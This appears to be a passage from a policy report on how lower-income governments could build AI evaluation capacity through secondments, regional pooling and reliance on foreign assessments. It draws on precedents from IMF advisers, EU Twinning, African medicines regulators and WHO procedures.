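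At the IMF, staff at headquarters guide the experts in the field and check their work. This support took only 3 to 4 per cent of spending on donor-funded projects, so it would be cheap to copy. An AI evaluator working alone in a ministry would need similar help, because one person is unlikely to know statistics, model access and cyber risk equally well.

Remote advice saves the cost of housing and flights. But the IMF's *Review of the Fund's Capacity Development Strategy* (2024) reports that poor internet connections and limits on sharing confidential files hamper it, especially in low-income countries. The review also found that video calls rarely build relationships as well as working in person does. AI evaluation should suit remote work better than tax reform does, since an adviser in London can read the code and the logs, though she would find it harder to learn by video that, for example,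 nurses had stopped using a chatbot.

### European officials paired with their neighbours

The European Union's Twinning programme is closer to a partnership between two offices. A member state sends an official to serve as a resident adviser in a partner government for 12 to 36 months, according to the European Commission's *What is Twinning?*. Each side also names a project leader, so the adviser has a counterpart in the host administration who shares responsibility for the results.

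GDSI's *Evaluation of the Twinning instrument in the period 2010-2017* (2019), which the Commission paid for, covers 527 projects in 20 countries near the EU. The projects cost €556.1 million in total and averaged about €1.2 million each, excluding 94 short "light" projects. Most of the projects reviewed appear to have achieved what their contracts required, but evidence of long-term impact was "more elusive", partly because the programme seldom followed up on projects after they ended.

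Twinning worked best where the host already had some capacity and was carrying out a wider reform. The Commission requires a host to have enough staff to work with the visitors as peers throughout the project. Kenya's small evaluation team might struggle to meet that condition, and a ministry with no evaluators could not. This pairing protects against dependence, but it excludes the governments with the greatest need unless they first hire at least one or two people.

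Finding officials to send has also become harder. Fewer member states were submitting proposals by the end of the period, and some projects attracted one bid or none. Tight budgets had made administrations less able and less willing to spare key staff for several years. AI safety institutes have even more reason to keep their staff, because so few people have the skills.

### The assessors who went to Copenhagen

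East African medicines regulators, by contrast, sent staff to Copenhagen when they began working together in 2012, to assess dossiers jointly with the WHO programme that checks medicines for international buyers. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum et al., 2024) reports that the region later dropped this model as unsustainable and now holds its assessment sessions in East Africa.

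They do not break down the costs, but these would add up. If six regulators each sent two assessors for two weeks, four times a year, and flights and living costs came to $5,000 per person per trip, travel would cost $240,000 a year. Each regulator would also lose 16 weeks of an assessor's time a year while applications piled up at home. A donor might pay for the flights for a few years, but the regulators would have to find the money when the grant ended.

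The secondments to Copenhagen were too expensive to continue, but they may still have been worthwhile. East African regulators later ran joint sessions at home, which suggests that the staff who trained in Copenhagen kept at least some of what they learned.

Governments could also send people on shorter trips within their region. In Liberia, the IMF's help included brief visits by officials from peer countries, and both IMF staff and the Liberian authorities thought these were better value than regional workshops. A Kenyan who had marked agents' answers for the Network could spend two weeks in Kigali helping Rwandan clinicians write a marking scheme.

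### How Britain's institute finds its staff

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) competes for staff with the companies it tests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with drawing top technical people into government despite paying less than the private sector. It still pays far more than the civil service normally would. One job advert, *Cyber Security Researcher*, offers £105,000 to £115,000 at a middle grade, of which £55,805 is basic salary and the rest is a "technical talent allowance".

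The institute has also hired some staff under exceptions to the rule that British civil servants must win their posts in open competition. The Civil Service Commission (2025), which enforces the rule, lists a research engineer and a technical engagement lead whom the institute took on this way for 24 months each. A separate exception covers secondments. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it and the institute worked out a suitable hiring process together. The commission's chief executive says this did not lower standards. According to the AI Security Institute, candidates for technical jobs face one or two skills tests and two to four interviews.

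Britain takes AI engineers on secondment as well as hiring them. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* (2025) invites people employed by British organisations to work in the science and technology department, of which the institute is part. The scheme refunds up to £85,000 a year of the fellow's salary. Fellows must have an employment contract that outlasts the placement.

A poorer government could copy the allowance, the 24-month contracts and the early talks with whoever regulates public hiring. The institute's other attractions, which probably include access to unreleased models and many technical colleagues, would be harder to copy. An allowance that doubles one engineer's pay may cause resentment in a ministry where doctors earn less. The British record is also short, and there seem to be no published figures on how long the institute's recruits stay.

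### Exchanges between AI institutes

Rich countries have agreed to exchange evaluators with one another. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* lists "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the two institutes would develop shared capabilities. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) promises a secondment scheme and shared priority access to British computing power. The Australian Government's (2026) summary of its May 2026 agreement with Britain mentions shared information and joint research but not secondments. None of these announcements gives the number of people to be exchanged, so they are evidence only of intentions.

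The public record appears to show no exchange, fellowship or secondment between AI safety institutes that involves a low- or lower-middle-income state. There is no sign that Kenya's evaluators have worked inside another Network member's institute, or the reverse. Informal visits may have taken place without an announcement.

The nearest thing to a staff exchange is a research centre, the African Hub for AI Safety, Security and Peace. iAfrica reports that the University of Cape Town will host it under a British and Canadian aid programme. The hub could train people whom African governments later hire, but it belongs to a university in an upper-middle-income country.

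Even a small exchange could be useful. Before the next joint test, one Kenyan evaluator could spend three months at Singapore's institute, learn to run the Kiswahili part from start to finish, and then run it from Nairobi with Singapore's staff on call. Singapore would have a Kiswahili speaker while it designed the marking guide.

A long posting in the other direction would be harder to arrange. If the IMF's ratio of benefits to salary applied, a British researcher on £110,000 would cost about £200,000 a year in Nairobi. A year away would also take up half of a 24-month contract. Cavanaugh and Camilleri already warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, which they call its most critical asset.

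### Whom does a borrowed expert work for?

A seconded expert's usual employer may want something from the host. The IMF's evaluators found that its lending programmes in Moldova and Senegal compromised its experts' role as trusted advisers. Officials had reason to be careful about what they told someone whose employer was also setting conditions for a loan. Hosts of ODI fellows face less pressure of this kind, though Ecorys was told that the scheme was a strong tool of British soft power.

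The conflict of interest would be sharpest if a developer lent an engineer to a ministry that was testing its model. A rival's engineer would have the opposite bias. The host can reduce the problem by directing the work itself, keeping the right to publish and barring secondees from judging their employer's products. Guaranteeing secondees their old jobs makes the problem worse, because someone who will be back at the company next year has good reason not to embarrass it. Company engineers are therefore safer to use for setting up software than for marking answers. Universities are usually a better source of markers, if they don't rely on the developer's grants.

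### Security clearance

An evaluator from Nairobi who joined Britain's AI Security Institute would have to pass its security checks. The institute requires a criminal record check and basic vetting, strongly prefers people who are eligible for a counter-terrorism check, and requires further checks for some roles. It may be able to hire people of any nationality, but some posts have needed a clearance that requires at least two years' residence in Britain, which would rule out most visitors on a one-year placement.

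Clearance is a serious obstacle to work on unreleased models but a minor one to much other work. The visitor could use open-weight models to learn how to build tests, check an automated judge and read transcripts of failed runs, which are the skills the childbirth evaluation needs. Limiting the visitor to these models should also avoid trouble with the American government.

Poorer governments need their own vetting for people seconded to them. A foreign evaluator who studies mobile-money fraud in Kenya might want to see complaint records that contain customers' names and account details. The government could remove the names first, or let a Kenyan colleague search the records and pass on only the totals.

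### When the trained person leaves

Medicines regulators and bank supervisors already train staff and then lose them to private employers, and a year at a famous institute would make an evaluator even more attractive to such employers. Governments sometimes respond with a bond, under which the employee promises to stay for a set time or repay the cost of the training.

A bond is weak protection when the gap in pay is large. Suppose a Kenyan evaluator earns $30,000 a year, has signed a bond for $40,000 and gets an offer of $120,000 from a foreign company. The extra pay would cover the bond in less than six months, and the company might pay it for her. A larger bond would be hard to enforce abroad and could put off the best applicants. Bonds may work better for short courses, where a promise to stay one more year is less of a burden.

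Training more than one person helps more. If each trained evaluator has a 25 per cent chance of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one remains after three years is 42 per cent with one evaluator, 67 per cent with two and 81 per cent with three. These figures hold only if evaluators leave independently, and colleagues often follow each other to the same company. The evaluators should also return to a defined task, such as running the next joint test, and teach it to someone else within a few months.

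A return guarantee from the home ministry costs little. It reassures an official who fears that her job will be filled while she is away, but it doesn't oblige her to come back.

### Foreign experts and local jobs

Critics worry that foreign advisers take jobs local people could do. A minister from Somaliland gave the usual reply in a promotional booklet by ODI (2022), saying that public institutions either lack qualified nationals or "can't afford them".

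A government may lack evaluators because nobody in the country has the skill or because it can't afford to hire those who do. In the first case, a foreign expert displaces no one and can train the first local evaluators. In the second, a donor could pay local people instead. The IMF's resident adviser costs about $315,000 a year, which would employ five local engineers at $60,000 each. Kenya has plenty of software engineers, so donors there should probably pay local salaries and use seconded experts only for rarer skills, such as designing tests for dangerous capabilities. Donors may resist, because they can end a secondment on a fixed date but may find it awkward to stop paying a ministry's staff.

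Pairing each foreign expert with a local evaluator is the most convincing safeguard, but it works only if the local post is filled. The donor can ask the ministry to fund and fill one permanent post before the expert arrives. The two can then run the first evaluation together, and the local evaluator would lead the second while the visitor only checked the work. If the ministry still couldn't run a third evaluation alone, the donor should find out why before paying for another year.

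## Regional pooling

Regional pooling means that several states share evaluators, assessments or a single body. A ministry that can't fund even one permanent evaluator could share one with its neighbours. In the loosest form, staff from several countries do the work together and each government makes its own decision, so it gives up only some staff time. In a closer arrangement, one country leads a function, such as inspections, for all the members. In the closest form, the states create one body whose decisions bind them.

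African medicines regulators have tried the two looser forms for more than a decade. Some small states have gone further in regulating banks and, to a lesser extent, telecoms.

### A dossier in southern Africa

ZaZiBoNa takes its name from Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia, whose medicines regulators founded it in 2013. All four regulators had backlogs, high staff turnover and few people who could assess complex products. The scheme now belongs to the Southern African Development Community, whose 16 members all take part. Nine are active members, meaning they have the laws and staff to assess medicines themselves.

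Suppose a company wants to sell a generic version of oxytocin in Zambia, Botswana and Malawi. Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Success of ZaZiBoNa*, describe what happens to its dossier:

1. The company sends the same dossier to all three regulators, pays each one's fee and asks for a joint assessment. At least two active members must receive the dossier.
2. A coordinator from Zimbabwe's regulator names one country as rapporteur, to write the first review, and another as co-rapporteur, to write a second. Here they might be Zambia and Botswana.
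3. WHO checks the quality of both reports.
4. Assessors from the active members discuss the reports at a joint session, held every three months, and agree on a single list of questions.
5. Each of the three regulators sends the company that list. The assessors then consider the answers, and usually finish after two rounds.
6. The group recommends for or against the medicine. Zambia, Botswana and Malawi each make their own decision, with a target of 90 days.

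In a hypothetical example, a full review takes 15 working days, so three separate reviews take 45. A joint assessment might take 15 days for the first review, five for the second and half a day for each of the nine active members at the session, or 24.5 in total. If Malawi then reviews the whole dossier again, the total rises to 39.5 days and the saving falls from 20.5 days to 5.5.

Members take turns hosting and paying for the sessions. Manufacturers' fees cover factory inspections, and donors, including the World Bank and the Gates Foundation, have provided other funding.

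In the first six years, the assessors met 24 times and considered 289 products, 95 per cent of them generics. By October 2019 they had finished with 203. They rejected 20 per cent of these, which suggests that the sessions were more than a formality. They recommended 56 per cent, and companies withdrew the rest.

*Regulatory Authority Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the scheme had assessed 333 dossiers by December 2021, with a median of 12 months to a recommendation against a target of nine. The scheme met the target in every year from 2014 to 2019 except 2018, when the median doubled to 18 months. Since the overall median was 12 months, the assessments of 2020 and 2021 probably missed the target too. No later total seems to be public, since *A Road Map for Strengthening and Diversifying Regulatory Pathways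 in Africa* (Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo, 2026) still uses the figure of 333.

Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo contrast the 12 months with the 650 days that some national procedures took. This comparison makes the scheme look faster than it is, because the 12 months cover only the time from the start of the joint assessment to the recommendation. Companies have described the target for the national decisions that follow as 90 working days, or about 126 calendar days, which brings the total to roughly 490 days even if every country decides on time. Tanzania, an active member, reported an average of 202 days for its own full reviews of generics in 2020 (Ngum, Ndomondo-Sigonda and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of the review models and approval timelines of authorities*).

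Only two of the nine active member regulators told Sithole and colleagues that the scheme led to faster approvals, although all nine said its training had improved their assessors' work. Companies were more positive, and 14 of the 19 surveyed in Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues' (2022) *Pharmaceutical Industry Evaluation of the Effectiveness and Efficiency of the ZaZiBoNa* listed shorter timelines among the benefits. But the survey covered only companies that had chosen to use the scheme, and ten of the 19 said other routes had become faster. Staff of Zimbabwe's regulator, which coordinates ZaZiBoNa, co-wrote both surveys.

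One drawback of the training was that some countries sent inexperienced assessors to learn on real dossiers. Sithole and colleagues recommend separating training from assessment so that only competent staff do the joint reviews. A group of AI evaluators would face the same choice. Beginners could learn by repeating an old evaluation whose answers the group already knows, while experienced staff handle the new one.

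### A fixed lead in the east, a rotating one in the west

The East African Community began its scheme in 2012. After its assessors stopped travelling to Copenhagen, it gave four regulators one function each to lead. Tanzania leads on evaluating medicines, Uganda on factory inspections, Rwanda on information systems and Kenya on quality management. Every application must go to Tanzania. Tanzanian staff write and check the first review, and assessors from the other members then discuss it at a joint session.

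The West African scheme, launched in 2017, held its first joint assessments in 2019. Seven regulators assess the dossiers, and all 15 countries then in the regional bloc could base decisions on the results. The lead role rotates among the seven every two years. Burkina Faso, one of the assessing countries, left the bloc in January 2025 along with Mali and Niger, which may complicate its role in the scheme.

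The table draws on a comparison by Sithole and colleagues, who surveyed all 23 participating regulators in 2021 and 2022.

| | Southern Africa | East Africa | West Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | Two countries, chosen for each dossier | Tanzania | A team from seven regulators |
| Where the company applies first | Every country where it wants to sell | Tanzania | The lead regulator |
| When it applies elsewhere | At the same time | Straight after the recommendation | Within two years of the recommendation |
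| Who sends it questions | Each country | The regional secretariat | The West African Health Organization |
| Target for a recommendation | 270 days | 315 days | 226 days |
| Target for national decisions | 90 days | 90 days | 90 days |
| Power to bind members | None | None | None |

The targets are hard to compare because they are measured from different points. The southern African target runs from when a joint session first discusses the dossier, while the others run from when staff have checked that it is complete. West Africa's shorter target may also help patients little if the company waits two years before applying in their country.

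All three schemes helped members agree on common requirements, share information and train assessors. With regional support, Burundi, Rwanda and Zanzibar set up semi-autonomous regulators where none had existed. Most regulators in every region said patients got good medicines sooner, though not more cheaply. East Africa was the only region where most regulators credited the scheme with shorter approval times.

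### How delay comes back

A recommendation from any of these schemes has no legal force. Only a body with a legal mandate can register a medicine, so a company with a favourable recommendation still needs each regulator to register its medicine.

In southern Africa, some regulators sent the agreed questions late or not at all. Companies then had to answer the same questions at different times, which delayed the joint recommendation. Expert committees meet more often in some countries than in others. Countries want different labels, and only South Africa asks for tests comparing how a generic and an approved version dissolve in three liquids. Companies sometimes make things worse by sending different dossiers to different countries. They also complained to Sithole and colleagues that they had nobody to turn to when a regulator was uncooperative.

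Simultaneous approval depends on the slowest regulator. If each of four countries had a 70 per cent chance of meeting its deadline, and their delays were independent, all four would meet theirs only 24 per cent of the time.

National review times vary widely in East Africa. In 2023, the average full review of a generic drug took 85 days in Tanzania, 284 in Uganda and 735 in Rwanda. These figures cover ordinary applications, but the same agencies handle the jointly assessed ones. Some members move quickly once they have a regional recommendation. Uganda and Zanzibar mainly check that the product is the one the region assessed, which took Zanzibar an average of 78 days. Tanzania does not offer this short check because it has no policy of mutual recognition, even though its staff write the region's first reviews.

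The founders of ZaZiBoNa accepted this weakness in return for a quick start. Regulators could join by signing an agreement among themselves, and they kept their fees and their right to decide. All nine active members now think a regional medicines authority would work best, if it were legally possible. In the meantime, eight of them want a regional unit to receive applications, track them and communicate with companies. This unit could deal with late letters, but it could not help when a committee refuses to decide.

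Most governments don't license AI models, so a recommendation would have no licensing decision to inform. The nearest equivalent is a ministry's decision whether to buy or use a model. Ministries that shared an evaluation could each promise to decide within 30 days of receiving the report and to publish their reasons if they departed from its recommendation. They could do this without a treaty, but nobody could force a minister to keep the promise.

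### The African Medicines Agency

In February 2019, the African Union's members adopted a treaty to create the African Medicines Agency. The agency, based in Kigali, did not begin full operations until October 2025. Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo attribute the delay to political disagreements, lack of money and differences between countries over regulation. By January 2026, 37 of the African Union's 55 members had signed the treaty.

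The agency is meant to bring national rules closer together and support African drug makers. It could also take on products that few national regulators can assess alone, such as new drugs and biological medicines. But it does not replace national approval, and each national regulator remains legally responsible for the medicines it authorises. Even if the agency assessed oxytocin very well, dozens of national regulators could still have to decide separately whether to approve it.

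Guzman and Petri-Hidalgo cite an estimate that the agency will need $100 million for its first five years, or $20 million a year, which is about the budget of Tanzania's regulator alone. That is a small sum for a continent, but members have not made clear how they will keep paying it. It is too early to judge the agency's work.

An AI agency created by treaty could face a similarly long wait. Governments that want one could start with a loose arrangement like ZaZiBoNa and negotiate the treaty while their evaluators work together.

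### Bodies with binding powers

The Eastern Caribbean Telecommunications Authority (ECTEL) serves states that are small but not poor. Dominica, Grenada, Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which together have just over half a million people, founded it by treaty in 2000. If a telecom regulator needs 30 staff plus one for every 200,000 customers, as in the earlier illustration, five separate regulators would need about 150 people in total, while a shared one would need about 33.

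The five states pool most of their telecom expertise in ECTEL but have given it only part of their regulatory power. They passed nearly identical telecom laws and let ECTEL plan the use of radio frequencies, review licence applications and advise on prices. Each state kept a national commission, and national authorities still issue the licences.

The pooling probably helped most in bargaining. Cable & Wireless, a British company, had a monopoly on the islands and was far better staffed than any of their governments. It gave up its exclusive rights after negotiating with the five states in 2001, and within a few years customers had rival mobile networks and lower prices. It is uncertain how much of this was due to ECTEL, since Jamaica opened its market at about the same time without a regional regulator. Each state still made its own laws, and when ECTEL's members later agreed on a new model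 law, some parliaments took years to pass it.

Bank supervision offers clearer examples of binding regional power. The eight members of the West African Economic and Monetary Union share a currency and a central bank. After a banking crisis in the 1980s, caused partly by loans to governments and state companies, they created a regional Banking Commission in 1990. The commission inspects banks in all eight countries and can discipline them. For most of the commission's history, national finance ministers formally licensed banks but needed its consent to do so.

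A regional supervisor is harder for one minister to pressure, and it can afford specialists whom Guinea-Bissau or Togo could not employ alone. Having one also let all eight countries adopt the Basel II and III standards together. But IMF reviews have repeatedly criticised slow action against banks with too little capital, including some state-owned ones. Binding powers do not help much if supervisors are reluctant to close a member's bank.

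The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank, founded in 1983, serves six independent states and two British territories. It supervises their commercial banks, and since new banking laws in 2015 it has also issued and revoked their licences, which national finance ministers used to do. Even before then, it could take over failing banks in an emergency, as it did with one in Antigua in 2011 and two in Anguilla in 2013. The takeovers helped prevent a wider panic, and the shared currency has kept its value against the US dollar since 1976. But the Antiguan case was not finally settled until 2015, and the Anguillan ones until 2016. The central bank could seize a bank without a government's help, but governments had to find much of the money and pass new laws to settle the bank's losses.

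A shared body can also be used against a member. In January 2022, after Mali's military rulers delayed elections, other West African leaders imposed sanctions. The central bank that Mali shares with its neighbours froze the government's accounts, and Mali missed payments on its debt. The freeze was a political decision, not a failure of bank supervision, but a state that got all its model access through a regional AI institute might worry about losing that access in an unrelated dispute. The institute's founding agreement could guarantee each member its own copy of the tests and results.

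### What ten regulators were missing

Few studies measure how much money pooling saves, though it is often presented as a way to save money. *Identifying and costing common gaps in Central and West Africa pharmaceutical regulation* (2024) comes closest. Ten regulators, five from each region, rated themselves in 2020 and 2021 against the 196 WHO requirements for a stable medicines system. Each was at one of the two lowest maturity levels. Together, their improvement plans contained 1,603 recommendations.

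| What the money would cover | Estimated cost for all ten |
|---|---|
| Every recommendation | $60 million |
| Every recommendation, without equipment, recruitment and infrastructure | $20 million |
| Common gaps only | $53 million |
| Common gaps, without equipment, recruitment and infrastructure | $16 million |
| Common gaps in four priority areas, with the same costs left out | $3.3 million |

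A requirement counted as a common gap if no more than half of the regulators had fully met it, and 152 of the 196 requirements did. The four priority areas, which covered 33 requirements, were quality management, good regulatory practice, readiness for health emergencies, and action against substandard and falsified medicines.

The figure of $3.3 million is low, at about $330,000 per country, but it would pay mostly for workshops, technical advice and written procedures, and not for hiring the people who would follow those procedures. Even the $60 million is probably too low, because eight of the ten countries had no estimates for equipment, recruitment and infrastructure. The study adds up national costs without comparing them with the cost of doing the work together, so it doesn't show how much pooling would save. It does show that the ten regulators have similar problems, which is a reason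 to try pooling. Many of its authors work for WHO or for regional bodies that might organise the workshops.

For AI too, a regional course on sample sizes and marking schemes would cost far less than evaluators' salaries. Governments would share the salary costs only if they shared the evaluators.

### Plans to pool AI evaluation

Three proposals or networks would pool some of this work among lower-income countries.

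| | Status | Money | Mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African AI safety institute | Proposed in 2025 | No published budget | Would test models, study risks and advise governments |
| Southeast Asian AI safety network | Declared in October 2025; not yet formally established in July 2026 | Left to ministers | Voluntary cooperation between states |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Launched in February 2026 | No published total | Research and advocacy by non-state bodies |

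Segun and colleagues want the African institute to test locally developed models, build tools to detect harm and represent Africa in international discussions. They also want it to seek enough computing power to evaluate frontier models. They propose an annual African Union forum, with an initial mandate of at least ten years. But they give the institute no binding powers and do not say who would pay for it, and no government appears to have committed money since. As they describe it, the institute would be most like ZaZiBoNa, but ZaZiBoNa draws on regulators that already employ assessors, and most African governments have no AI evaluators to send.

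The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), whose members range from Singapore to lower-middle-income states such as Cambodia and Laos, has gone further. Its leaders adopted a declaration on an AI safety network, ASEAN AI SAFE, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025 (ASEAN, 2025). Two days later, The Star's *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL* (2025) reported that the headquarters would open early in 2026. Digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, according to The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026). Yet in July, ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising to establish the network formally "within this year" (Kao, 2026, *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance*).

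The network is voluntary and non-binding, and ministers still had to settle how to fund it, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The US-ASEAN Business Council, which represents American companies in the region, describes a planned secretariat overseen by a council of senior officials. The published plans stress training, research and good practice but don't commit the secretariat to running tests, so Cambodia may get only advice on evaluation.

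The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI already has organisations to do its work, including research centres in India, Africa and Brazil. Besides its projects on benchmarks, purchasing and tools for doctors, it plans to classify AI harms related to gender and study AI's effects on jobs. Ministries could use its purchasing guidelines soonest, because they don't have to join anything to do so. But the network is also meant for advocacy, and no government has to respond to its findings. Digital Watch mentions promises of infrastructure investment and data from industry partners such as Microsoft, but gives no sum. That support could help, but Microsoft should have no say in how the network scores AI systems, because it sells them.

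At the launch, Balaraman Ravindran of the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras warned that several networks were starting at once, including others in Africa and China and at the United Nations. He wanted them to coordinate rather than compete. Small countries have good reason to agree, because taking part in each network uses staff time. If four networks each hold two meetings a year, and each meeting takes one official a week, a team of two loses eight weeks of work a year.

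Any of the three would also have to work faster than the medicines schemes. A recommendation that takes 12 months is still useful for oxytocin, but by then an AI developer may have withdrawn the version that the evaluators tested. Members could reasonably meet quarterly to agree on questions, marking schemes and software. One member could then run the test on each new version within days and send the answers to the others for marking.

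### Members with different languages and risks

Critics of pooling can argue that a shared test may suit none of its users. At the New Delhi launch, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example relevant to the childbirth model. When a pregnant woman's waters break, speakers of some local languages use a phrase that literally means "thrown away water". A model could easily misunderstand the phrase, and a test translated from English might never include it. Chenai Chair of the Masakhane African Language Hub added that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that Masakhane works on about 50.

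Language also delayed a joint scheme among West Africa's medicines regulators, who work in English, French and Portuguese. They still got it running, and a dossier needs far less cultural adaptation than a conversation with a patient.

Pooling saves more work when members can share more of a test. Suppose five countries each need 300 medical questions, and a clinician takes half an hour to write one. Working separately, they would need 750 hours. If they instead write 200 shared questions once and 100 local ones each, writing takes 350 hours. Each country also spends ten minutes adapting and checking each shared question, which adds 167 hours in all. The total is 517 hours, 31 per cent less than working separately. If they can share only 100 questions, the saving falls to 16 per cent.

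The objection therefore applies to only part of the work. Clinicians have to write some questions locally, but the software, the statistics and the method for checking an automated judge can be the same everywhere. Members could also group by language instead of geography. Kenya and Tanzania could share Kiswahili-speaking markers for a test of nurses' questions, while Senegal might have more to share with other French-speaking countries.

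Differences in risk between members matter less when they choose tests one at a time. ZaZiBoNa assesses a medicine if at least two active members have received the application, even if the others have no interest in it. An AI scheme with the same rule could test models on mobile-money fraud for Kenya and Tanzania and on crop advice for Malawi and Zambia. Bodies that make binding rules have less of this freedom because the same rules cover every member.

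### When one member is much stronger

The strongest members do more of the work. In 2021, the nine active members assigned 94 assessors to ZaZiBoNa. Tanzania and Zimbabwe supplied 20 each, Zambia 14 and South Africa 12, together 70 per cent of the total. The Democratic Republic of the Congo assigned only four of its 75 assessors. Five of the nine regulators complained of an unequal workload.

A country can do more of the work without controlling the result. In southern Africa, the rapporteur changes from one dossier to the next, a second country checks the review, and assessors from all the active members can challenge it. East Africa depends much more on Tanzania. This is sensible because Tanzania's regulator was the first in Africa to reach maturity level 3, but a mistake or a strike there would affect every application. Tanzania's neighbours also get less practice at writing first reviews.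 West Africa's two-year rotation spreads the experience, though each handover probably causes some delay.

Outsiders can also dominate a regional body. France, which guaranteed the West African currency, had a representative on the Banking Commission until a reform agreed in 2019. A donor or foreign AI institute that supplied most of a regional body's computing power might expect a similar seat.

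In Southeast Asia, Singapore has the software and experience to run every test. If it also wrote the scoring rules, Cambodia and Laos would have the same role that Kenya had in the Network's joint tests. Having the headquarters in Kuala Lumpur won't prevent that by itself. Singapore could run the models while another member set the scoring rules for each harm and a third checked a sample of the scores. Cambodia might lead on online scams if its officials were willing to publish what they found.

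A scheme should also bar a government from leading the evaluation of a product while that government is negotiating with the developer. Rwanda and Kenya both have agreements with Anthropic, so another country, perhaps Tanzania or Uganda, would need to lead a joint East African test of Claude. Kenya's evaluators could still mark the Kiswahili answers if another country's markers checked some of them.

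## Reliance on foreign evaluations

A government with few evaluators can start from an evaluation by a stronger body abroad. Medicines regulators often do this and call it reliance. WHO (2021) defines reliance as an authority taking another authority's assessments into account and giving them "significant weight" when making its own decision. The relying authority remains responsible for its decision. The body whose assessment it uses is called the reference authority, such as the European Medicines Agency or WHO itself.

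### Reliance, recognition and copying

Suppose the European agency has approved a brand of oxytocin, and the maker now wants to sell it in Malawi. Malawi's regulator practises reliance if it reads the European assessment, checks that the conclusions hold in Malawi and makes its own decision. Under recognition, it would accept the European decision without further assessment. Recognition usually requires a binding law or treaty, and WHO wants evidence that the European requirements are strict enough to satisfy Malawi's. An official who approves the brand just because it is on a European list is copying, without knowing whether the vials bound for Malawi come from the same factory or can withstand the heat.

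WHO also wants regulators to publish a list of the authorities they rely on and the criteria for choosing them, and to use the original assessment where they can. If Malawi relied on Zambia's approval, and Zambia had relied on Europe's, a product approved by mistake in Europe would appear to have passed three separate assessments.

### Verification, abridged review and full review

How much work remains depends on the type of review. *Evaluation of the Review Models and Approval Timelines* (Sithole, Mahlangu and colleagues, 2021) describes three types and how six members of the Southern African Development Community use them.

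In a verification review, the regulator confirms that the product, including its dose and warnings, matches one that a reference authority has approved. The formal definition requires two earlier approvals, but most of the regulators accepted one. In an abridged review, the regulator also examines selected evidence against local conditions. For oxytocin, it might look only at how long the vials last in clinics where the refrigerator often loses power. In a full review, the regulator itself assesses all the evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness.

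A drug regulator that relies on a foreign assessment needs the full report, because public versions often leave out trade secrets and the questions that assessors put to the company. *Implementation of a Framework for an Abridged Review Using Good Reliance Practices* (Keyter, Salek et al., 2020) surveyed six regulators, mostly in richer countries, and five wanted the unredacted report. The regulator also needs proof that the product is the same one the foreign authority assessed, including its ingredients and manufacturing process. It also needs the legal power to refuse a product that the foreign authority approved, because otherwise its review can't change the outcome.

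Many regulators lack the first of these. Of the six that Sithole and colleagues studied, only South Africa and Zambia had agreements that gave them unredacted reports from leading foreign regulators. Mozambique and Zimbabwe therefore limited verification to medicines that the region's joint scheme had recommended or that WHO had prequalified. (Prequalification is WHO's check on medicines for international buyers.)

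Prequalified generics got through much faster than others in 2020. The table gives average approval times in calendar days.

| Regulator | Generics | Prequalified generics | Number of prequalified generics approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozambique | 398 | 118 | 9 |
| Namibia | 158 | 131 | 1 |
| Tanzania | 202 | 83 | 7 |
| Zambia | 214 | 53 | 28 |
| Zimbabwe | 696 | 137 | 7 |

The numbers are small. Companies that have been through prequalification also tend to have their documents in order, so reliance probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

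### WHO's collaborative procedure

WHO has a standard procedure for this kind of reliance. According to WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for prequalified medicines and vaccines*, the company sends the national regulator the same dossier that WHO approved and allows WHO to share its reports. WHO puts these on a secure website that only named officials can open. The regulator promises to decide within 90 days of getting access. WHO's *Collaborative Registration Procedure for medical products* gives the target as 90 working days, which is about 126 calendar days.

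A parallel version covers products that a strict national or regional regulator has approved. According to WHO, that regulator, the reference authority, confirms that the data are authentic and may agree to explain its decision, so an official in Lilongwe can ask why a European regulator accepted a study.

Use of the procedure has grown quickly. *The World Health Organization Prequalification Program and Clinical Pharmacology in 2030* (Blaschke, Lumpkin and Hartman, 2019) counted 403 drug registrations since 2013. WHO's *Department of Regulation and Prequalification* (2026) reports a total of 1,712 registrations for all products by the end of 2025, including 198 that year.

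Estimates of its speed vary. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* puts the median at 90 days, compared with a conservative estimate of two years for ordinary registration. For the parallel version, *Facilitated Regulatory Pathways through Reliance* (Roldão Santos, 2025) reports yearly medians of 76 to 131 working days from 2021 to 2025, with four of the five above 90. But these medians include the time companies took to answer questions, which the target excludes, so they don't show how often regulators met the target.

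Some quick approvals depended on more than a year of preparation by others. In November 2025, Zambia approved lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV infection, after 12 working days, and Zimbabwe after 18. Both used the European agency's assessment. South Africa, which reviewed the drug itself, received the application in March and approved it at the end of October. However, the European agency, WHO and the manufacturer had been planning the quick approvals since 2024.

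Reliance also can't help until a company applies. *Speeding Access to Vaccines and Medicines in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ahonkhai, Martins and colleagues, 2016) found that four to seven years typically passed between a product's first submission anywhere and its last approval among 20 African countries. African regulators often repeated work that others had done, partly to make sure they were getting the same product. But companies also spread out their applications, and for new drugs a median of 52 months separated the first from the last. The data are from 2012, and the researchers work for the Gates Foundation, which has promoted faster registration.

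### How South Africa cleared its backlog

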